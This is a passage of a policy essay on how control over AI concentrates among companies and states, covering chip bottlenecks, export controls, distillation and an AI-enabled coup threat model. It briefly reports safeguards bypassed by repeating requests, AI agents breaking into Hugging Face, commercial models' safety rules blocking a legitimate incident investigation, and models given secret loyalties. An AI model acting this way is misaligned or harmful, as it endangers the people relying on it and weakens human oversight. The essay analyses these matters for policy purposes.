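It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's general estimate was three months in October 2025, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had widened since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. But in hacking, AISI first measured a gap of 6 to 10 months and later found the shorter one. A lag of three to ten months fits all of these estimates.

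A short lag can still leave a large difference in ability. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Developers may stop releasing their weights. An open model earns its developer little directly, and Rhodium Group reports that some Chinese companies now require larger commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, is closed, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Other companies have moved toward open models. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes two new American entrants, and PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Mistral, a French company, released the weights of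 its Large 4 model in November. Nvidia has a commercial reason to give models away, since people who run them need chips.

### Bottlenecks in chips and power

Chips are the best evidence for the argument that AI will inevitably be concentrated in few hands. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, cites an estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 92 percent of the most advanced chips, and TSMC relies on lithography machines that almost no company but ASML can supply. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. Rhodium Group says that two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold about 85 percent of that market and the American company Micron holds the rest.

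A shortage of any one part can hold up the whole chip. Rhodium Group calculates that China could make enough processors for 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027 if its factories did badly, and for more than 6 million if they did well. For comparison, Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. But China cannot finish the Huawei chips without enough memory, and its leading memory company has not yet proved that it can mass-produce the right kind.

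These bottlenecks concentrate power among companies more than among countries. The companies are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, while China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 minerals that Rhodium Group counts as strategic. No superpower controls the whole chain, as Liu argues, but Späth calls the countries' mutual dependence asymmetric. Washington could press the Dutch government over ASML's sales by threatening to withhold the American parts in the company's machines.

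Customers are also trying to get around the bottlenecks. Japan has put more than $16 billion of public money into Rapidus, a start-up that aims to mass-produce the most advanced chips. In Shenzhen, former ASML engineers have built a copy of the company's best type of lithography machine, though in June 2026 it was unclear whether it fully worked. Such projects take many years and can fail, so the bottlenecks will probably last for the rest of the decade, but they are not permanent.

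China has the advantage in electricity. Rhodium Group expects China to have enough spare power by 2030 for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American chips, more than double the capacity it projects for the United States. Huawei's system needs 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing, so with Huawei's chips that power would support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts with American ones, still enough to match total American capacity in 2030. In the United States, waiting lists for grid connections and permits delay new supply. If chips became plentiful and electricity scarce, the same economic forces that now favour American companies could favour Chinese ones.

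Pavel, Ke and colleagues made the opposite mistake in *AI and Geopolitics* (2023). They thought that AI lacked obvious inputs for governments to control because data and computing power were widely available, but Washington had begun to restrict China's access to chips a year earlier.

### Researchers, data and customers

In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Myers West argues that a few companies have shaped the whole field to suit themselves. They own the cloud services and the data, and for more than a decade they have influenced what researchers consider the leading edge. Because these companies had abundant computing power, AI research moved towards methods that need a lot of it. She concludes that "there is nothing inevitable about the trajectory for this technology" and points out that AI has meant very different things over 70 years, including systems built from hand-written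 rules.

Her history shows that developers could have taken another path, and still might, but not that a company leaving the present path today could compete. To persuade a sceptic, someone would have to build a small system that did the work of a very large one without copying it.

Money and chips attract researchers. Ho estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But researchers take their knowledge with them when they leave, and some have left OpenAI for much smaller companies such as Mistral. Large companies also learn from their customers, whose use of a model shows where it fails. This may explain the suspicion in the 17-benchmark analysis that open models are further behind on real work than on any test.

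Customers are a less secure advantage than they look, because they can easily switch AI models. Rhodium Group reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, partly by sending routine work to cheap Chinese open-weight models. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) think the newest open models can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. Leading AI companies have responded by cutting prices. TecAdmin lists Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at $40 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, down from $50 for the previous version, while Qwen4-Max costs $4.50.

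If followers take the routine work, the leaders have to fund each new generation of models with income from the difficult work that only their models can do. That work could still be enormously profitable, but its income is less certain than the inevitability argument assumes.

### If AI takes over AI research

The lags described so far hold only if followers improve about as fast as the leader, which they might not do in an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute stays ten months behind. If AI systems that do research raised the leader's progress from 15-fold to 225-fold a year while the follower's stayed at 15-fold, the gap in effective compute would grow from tenfold to 150-fold in a year. The follower might get similar systems ten months later, but by then it would be much further behind and would still have fewer chips to run them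 on.

Whether research by AI would keep accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research on a fixed number of chips. Each time its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes more work. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

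2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months and r is 2, the next takes about four months and the one after it three. The whole endless series would fit into 21 months, so some physical limit would have to stop it. If r is 0.5, the second doubling takes a year and the third takes two, and the explosion fizzles out.

Nobody knows r with much confidence. The number of human researchers and the amount of compute have grown together, which makes it hard to tell which of them produced the progress. The simple model also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. They would do less than that if they had to queue for chips to run their experiments, and Ho's finding that experiments take most of a laboratory's compute suggests that they would. More efficient software would reduce the compute that some experiments need, so the shortage of chips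 would limit the gain from extra researchers but perhaps not eliminate it.

In April 2026 Ho thought that AI's help with AI research was perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and that this would probably change within a few years. By September Amodei said that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He has better information than any outsider, but he also has a commercial interest in the claim because his company sells AI.

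Outsiders can check whether followers are falling behind. If AI were already giving the leaders a runaway advantage, the lag should be growing quickly on every measure, and it is not. This is some evidence that no explosion was under way in late 2026, but much weaker evidence that none will start. A company could also keep its best system for its own research, and the published lag would then look normal while the real one grew. Anthropic already sells Mythos 5.2, a version of its flagship with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has approved.

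The evidence therefore supports taking an intelligence explosion seriously but not planning as if it were certain. It is also the most important part of the argument that AI will inevitably end up in few hands, because the other advantages alone seem to produce a lead of only months.

### Few companies and few countries

Control over AI can be concentrated among companies without being concentrated among states. Four American companies could take nearly all the world's AI revenue while the United States and China both had systems good enough for any military or economic purpose. If Google bought OpenAI, there would be one fewer leading company, but the balance between the two countries would hardly change. If Mistral caught up, France would join the leading countries, but American companies would still dominate the market.

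The United States leads at the frontier of AI, but no single American company holds that lead. Epoch AI finds that every model to set a new record on its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Google controls the most AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but it has not pulled away from its rivals. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. Chinese companies lead in free distribution. Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese models made up 41 percent of model downloads from Hugging Face in 2025 and American models 31 percent, though a download does not prove that anyone used the model.

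High fixed costs can explain why there are few leading companies, but not why they are all in one country. That depends on who can raise the money, buy the chips and connect a data centre to the grid, and governments influence all three.

### Being first or having enough

Späth argues that AI is two contests. He thinks the United States and China need to be first, while every other state needs only "strategically sufficient" AI, which it can get without building a frontier model. He says open models are "for now" the great equaliser.

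The distinction is useful, but it fits uses of AI better than it fits countries. A hospital that reads X-rays with last year's best model gets the same benefit whatever anyone else has. The same is true of a terrorist who wants help with a virus. For these uses, a fixed level of capability is enough, and its falling cost determines who has it. A navy hunting submarines, however, needs to be better than the people hiding them, so what was enough last year may be useless today. China, the United States and Brazil all have many uses of both kinds.

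Even in war, the AI a military needs can be surprisingly cheap. Späth reports that the American military's targeting system, which used Anthropic's Claude, processed about 20 billion tokens on its busiest days during the 2026 campaign against Iran. At Fable 5.2's price for output, that many tokens would cost $800,000 a day, which dozens of governments could afford. The satellites, aircraft and missiles that made the system's answers useful would be much harder for them to afford.

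Hacking can involve both kinds of use. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, complained of "one-way transparency" after Anthropic built its Mythos model. The Americans could find flaws in Chinese software that the Chinese could not yet see, so a lead of a few months was valuable even though China would eventually catch up. But weaker models can also do a lot of damage. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Weaker models can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, safety rules stopped commercial models from helping the company investigate, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to contain the attack.

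If being first to build the most advanced AI decides the outcome, an agreement between the United States and China would need to bind only a handful of companies, but the temptation to cheat would be strongest. A limit on the most advanced models would do less good if having capable enough AI matters more than being first, because the capabilities it was meant to contain could be free to download within a year or so.

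## How state decisions concentrate or spread control over AI

High costs favour a few companies, but governments help decide which companies and in which countries. The United States has done this most directly with export controls designed to leave China with fewer advanced chips than Chinese companies wanted to buy. The controls are therefore the main test of whether the concentration of AI power is a policy choice. If China would be just as far behind without them, economics explains most of the American lead.

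### Four years of export controls

The Commerce Department issued the first broad export controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The bureau, which runs the controls for the department, says they restrict China's ability to buy such chips and to make its own, because the chips are critical for military advantage.

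The 2022 rule restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that exchange and legally sold the modified chips to China. In October 2023 the bureau replaced this test with one based on computing power relative to a chip's size. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop companies from shipping chips through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.

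In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to ration chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, dozens of countries including India, Poland and Israel faced national caps, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could buy none. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, 2025) compares this system to Allied rationing in the First World War. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models.

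The Trump administration never enforced it. When the administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China in the summer of 2025, it asked for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's maximum speed, for a 25 percent share. These commissions suggest that the administration had several aims.

Earlier rules allowed a Malaysian company to buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a Chinese developer. Under the rule of 16 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China, or in another restricted country, more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations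 per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s.

With that many H200s, the earlier example's training run of 10²⁷ operations would take more than a century. A Chinese company could rent fewer chips from each of hundreds of data centres, but the rule counts sites that share work as one. Scattered chips would therefore be useful for answering customers' questions but not for training a single large model. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

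The threshold looks strange given that Washington has licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. One possible reason is that data centres abroad can offer Nvidia's newer chips, which China is not allowed to buy. Another is that different people made the two decisions. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although the Commerce Department issued it.

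The rule is meant to keep AI power away from China, but it can also concentrate that power among American companies by strengthening them against firms in friendly countries. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but companies based in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. Microsoft can therefore install chips in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless they already have separate approval.

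### How far behind China is

The controls are supposed to leave Chinese laboratories with less compute and therefore worse models. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. From past trends, it calculates that this advantage alone should put China about 13 months behind. The formula used earlier for a follower with less compute gives a similar answer:

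ln 16 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.02 years

or just over 12 months. Chinese models have in fact trailed by about seven months on average. The institute thinks distillation, training a model on another's outputs, accounts for most of the difference.

American and Chinese accounts of how far Chinese models trail American ones differ widely. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested about two. CAISI is part of the US government, a party to the competition, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of the questions were secret. On a public test of graduate-level science, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44 and 78.

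Easy tests help to explain the figures that are more flattering to China. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) claims that the gap has shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But a gap in percentage points shrinks on any test that has become easy for every model, regardless of who is ahead on harder work. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reports that China is rapidly closing the gap and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model. In the magazine's own experiment, seven models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. Kimi K3 built its site for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. The experiment is useful for comparing costs, but a task that most models complete cannot show which is the most capable.

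AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in 2026 that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older on short hacking tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives more weight to the first result because it rests on many more tasks. It also warns that neither result shows whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026.

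A joint test of Kimi K3 in July suggests they had not yet done so. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the same simulated attack, while the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, and K3 turned none. But K3 did complete the whole network attack once in ten attempts, which would be enough for a patient criminal with a poorly defended target.

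Measures of the best model also leave out how many copies a country can run. If the United States and China had equally good models, 16 times the compute would still let American companies run up to 16 times as many copies working as researchers or hackers. By this measure, control over AI is much more concentrated than a seven-month lag suggests.

### Smuggling, renting, copying and building

Chinese developers have several ways around the controls, including smuggling, though estimates of its scale are too vague to support firm conclusions. The best-known current case concerns Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that several agencies wanted to put it on a list of suspected smugglers, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning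 about the company in May. The suspicions are unproven, but the delay suggests that enforcement depends on whether officials are willing to act.

It is too early to judge the curbs on renting. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of the controls and a crackdown on distillation. Ahmed was writing eleven days after the bureau released the November rule, which gives data centres already serving Chinese customers until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

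Distillation does not require smuggled hardware. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), notes that companies often use it legitimately, for example to make small versions of their own models, but the dispute is over distilling another company's models without permission. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to distil its models, in over 16 million exchanges. ChinaTalk adds that in September 2026 Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. However, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reports that Chinese research papers from 2024 to 2026 also describe distillation, including the unauthorised kind.

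How much China gains from distillation is harder to establish. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that repeated copying explains the progress of Chinese models better than independent invention, because they have stayed a steady few months behind. But a laboratory with a constant fraction of the leader's compute would also stay a constant number of months behind, even if it copied nothing. The Institute for Progress makes a better argument by comparing the actual lag with the lag expected from China's compute. Its estimate that distillation recovers 6.5 months still relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's published experiments with its R1 model.

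American companies are now unintentionally testing that estimate by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation reduces the Chinese lag by six months, the lag should grow considerably during 2027. It may not, because customers still need to see the code a model writes and the commands it runs, and Chinese laboratories can train on those. Resellers also offer access to Claude through foreign proxies.

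China's last option is to build its own chips. Memory is the part most likely to limit production, which is some evidence that controls on memory and chipmaking machines matter more than controls on finished chips. Washington can quickly reverse a ban on H200 sales, but a factory that lacks a machine or a supplier may need years to find a substitute.

### What would have happened without the controls

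A seven-month lag does not show whether the controls work unless we also know how much compute China would have had without them. American companies would probably still have had more compute, because they have more money. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

If, as before, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year and distillation halves the lag, a 16-fold American advantage puts China about six months behind. The table shows how much of that lag the controls would have caused under different guesses about what the advantage would have been without them.

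| American advantage in compute without controls | Chinese lag without controls | Lag due to the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5 months | 1 month |
| 5-fold | 3.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 2-fold | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |

All three rows fit the observed lag. We can't choose between them without a good measurement from before the controls, and Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries begins only in 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. He was in a position to know, so his remark makes the first row less likely for DeepSeek, although a poorer laboratory might have answered differently.

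The table also covers only the short run. If the controls sped up China's drive for self-reliance, as Ryan Hass argues, they could reduce the American advantage in the 2030s after increasing it in the 2020s.

Advocates of controls often say that a longer lead would let the United States slow down safely. Anthropic, for example, wants tighter limits on chips and distillation so that democracies have a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a neck-and-neck race. The researcher Zilan Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China would make any lead seem too small. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that the lead may be less fragile than advocates of controls assume. If Chinese laboratories get half their speed from following American ones, an American company that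 holds back a new model for six months also delays the Chinese laboratories that would have learned from it.

### What the controls have cost in talks with Beijing

China has retaliated against some of the controls. The day after the December 2024 rule, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed firms. China's commerce ministry called this "extremely egregious", according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. Ten days later, China announced broad controls on rare earths, the metals in many motors and magnets.

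After trade talks, the United States suspended the ownership rule until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*), and China suspended its newest rare-earth controls for the same period. The American rule had been in force for about six weeks. Washington had treated it as a matter of national security, but suspended it once China threatened to stop selling rare earths that American factories needed.

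The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking about AI. They agreed on a dialogue in September 2026 with most of the controls in place, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on the day the November rule took effect. Perhaps Beijing wants the talks enough to put up with the controls, or perhaps the controls are one reason it wants to talk. But the controls may reduce what the talks achieve. A limit on AI development would depend on knowing how many chips China has, and a Chinese official who believes that Washington will use any information to tighten the controls has good reason not to discuss that.

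### One national project or several

The US government also affects how concentrated AI power becomes through its domestic policy. Its most drastic option would be to merge the leading American companies into one national project, as the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project implied. So far it has stopped well short of that. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, gives scientists AI tools built on federal data and supercomputers but leaves OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as private competitors.

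In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought tentatively concluded that a single project would be a mistake. It would end the race among American companies, so it could pause without losing ground to a domestic rival, but it might alarm China into racing harder. It would have fewer sites to guard, though each would be a more valuable target for spies. They found the effects on racing and security hard to predict, and thought the clearest effect was that a single project would concentrate power.

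The original Manhattan Project shows how secrecy can weaken oversight. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, began asking about the project's factories. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. Truman became vice-president in January 1945 but did not get a full briefing on the bomb until almost two weeks after he became president. A secret AI project could leave Congress just as uninformed, and the AI it produced, unlike the bomb, might be useful against Congress.

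### Buying, subsidising, suing and auditing

Governments can change the number of serious AI developers by choosing which ones to buy from. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which helped it keep four suppliers. But a large customer can also punish a supplier. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

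Having several suppliers made Anthropic's refusal possible but also less effective. A company can refuse a government that does not own it, and the government can then buy from a competitor. The refusal would have been a serious obstacle if Anthropic had been the only supplier. If a national project had built the models, there might have been no one able to refuse.

Chip subsidies tend to favour large companies, because few others can build a factory. But they can spread production among countries, as American grants did by helping TSMC build factories in Arizona. Public computing centres for universities spread access more widely, but they have too little compute to train a frontier model.

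Competition law is slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025. By then, ChatGPT had become a competitor to Google independently of the case. The law could do more by preventing AI companies from becoming permanently dependent on the large firms that invest in them. The Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that some of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's investment deals with OpenAI and Anthropic required the AI company to spend much of the money on its investor's cloud services.

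Antitrust law can also hinder safety by making it risky for companies to agree to slow down together. Sharing information is easier, and the leading American companies already use an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to help each other detect distillation. Fudan University complains that this was not part of the forum's publicly stated agenda of safety research. The cooperation shows that competitors can work together quickly when their profits are at stake, though Americans may regard it as self-defence.

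Mandatory audits would make powerful developers answer to someone outside the company, but they could also drive out smaller ones. An audit that costs $20 million would take 0.2 percent of a $10 billion research budget and 20 percent of a $100 million one. A government can spare smaller developers much of this cost by auditing only the most capable models or by paying for the audits itself.

### The models that Washington switched off

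On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two versions of its most powerful model, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

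The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls of its kind.

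The government eased the controls in stages. By 27 June it had let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. Bove puts the first group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Howard Lutnick announced that the controls "are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common way to rate attempts to bypass safeguards.

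Anthropic was then worth nearly $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it obeyed the order within hours. This is good evidence that AI companies have not yet grown beyond the control of states. The way officials used that control is less reassuring, because they acted by letter, without giving detailed reasons, against a company that had recently defied the Pentagon. That dispute may have had nothing to do with the order, but outsiders could not tell without published reasoning.

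Foreign customers learned that Washington could, without warning, take away a model they relied on. The November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on model weights, but Washington could presumably cut off access again by sending another letter. A hospital in France or Brazil might prefer a Chinese open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw once it is downloaded. Cutting off foreign customers concentrates power in the short run but may later spread it by sending them to other suppliers.

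### How victory abroad could endanger democracy at home

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Like Aschenbrenner, they worry about robotic forces that would obey any order, even one that human soldiers might refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, for example, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament held back, and within hours legislators voted to end it.

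Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that openly obey him. An executive or engineer at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which might pass unnoticed into later models if AI systems build their own successors. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the AI systems most capable of hacking, planning and designing weapons.

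Competition with China could make each of these easier. It gives a government reasons to automate its forces quickly, keep its best models secret and treat critics as national security threats. If the United States then won a decisive strategic advantage, whoever controlled its AI would also have little to fear from foreign governments. The argument for American primacy depends on American checks on power, which the competition could weaken before the United States achieved that primacy.

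This argument is about what future AI systems could do, and no one has carried out such a coup. Armed forces test new equipment slowly, and generals have reasons not to hand everything to a machine that might obey someone else. The argument also applies to China, where a leader with a perfectly obedient robot army would need the Communist Party less. His colleagues might therefore want limits on military AI to protect themselves. Defenders of American primacy can still prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, but domestic safeguards adopted after that victory might come too late.

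### The dangers of spreading control

Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, having independent experts look for secret loyalties, and giving several parts of government access to the best systems. They also want governments to buy from more than one developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer has a 5 percent chance of having a secret loyalty in its models. If one company supplies all the army's AI, the chance of a compromised army is 5 percent. If three companies each supply a third and a coup needs at least two of them, the chance falls to

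3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 percent

provided that the three are independent. But the chance that at least one of the three is compromised rises to 14 percent. Having more developers is safer when wrongdoers must control most of the systems, and more dangerous when one system is enough to do the harm.

The main objection to spreading advanced AI widely is that one system may be enough to help a terrorist make a virus. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. More developers also usually make the race more dangerous, as in Armstrong's model.

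The two dangers do not require opposite policies, however. Preventing a coup requires several independent developers and overseers, and a country can have these while keeping the most dangerous abilities from millions of anonymous users to prevent misuse. For example, four companies could keep their model weights secure while Congress, the courts, outside auditors and allied governments all had some view of what the models were doing. The companies would still race each other, so this arrangement would work best with common safety rules that none of them could gain by breaking.

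It would also do little against a president with lawful command of the armed forces, who could give all the suppliers the same order. In that case, the important choice is whether military AI must refuse unlawful orders and who decides which orders are unlawful. Congress could settle both questions before the systems exist, when no one yet knows whose orders they would refuse.

The sources of concentration differ in how easily anyone can change them. The times in the table are rough judgements.

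| Source of concentration | Who can change it | How fast | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| American limits on selling and renting chips | The US president and Commerce Department | Days to months | Looser limits strengthen China; tighter ones cost sales and invite retaliation |
| Scarce chipmaking machines and memory | The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea; China by making its own | Years | Tens of billions of dollars, or the loss of a means of pressure |
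| Rising cost of frontier training | Governments, by paying for public computing | Years | Public money, and perhaps more competitors in the race |
| Closed models | Developers, by publishing weights | Hours, but with no way back | Misuse that nobody can stop by withdrawing the model |
| Foreign dependence on American models | Washington, by guaranteeing access; customers, by switching | Weeks to years | Less American control, or reliance on Chinese suppliers |
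| Companies' dependence on a few cloud providers | Competition authorities and courts | About five years for a major case | Long lawsuits, and less money from large investors |
| A single national project | The US president and Congress, by not creating one | At once | Harder security, and continued racing at home |
| Military AI that obeys one person | Congress and the armed forces; in China, the Communist Party's leaders | Months to years, and much harder after deployment | Slower automation than a rival with no such limits |
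| AI that speeds up its developer's own research | Developers; governments, through a speed limit | Weeks for one company, years for a treaty | Part of the lead over any rival that does not slow down |
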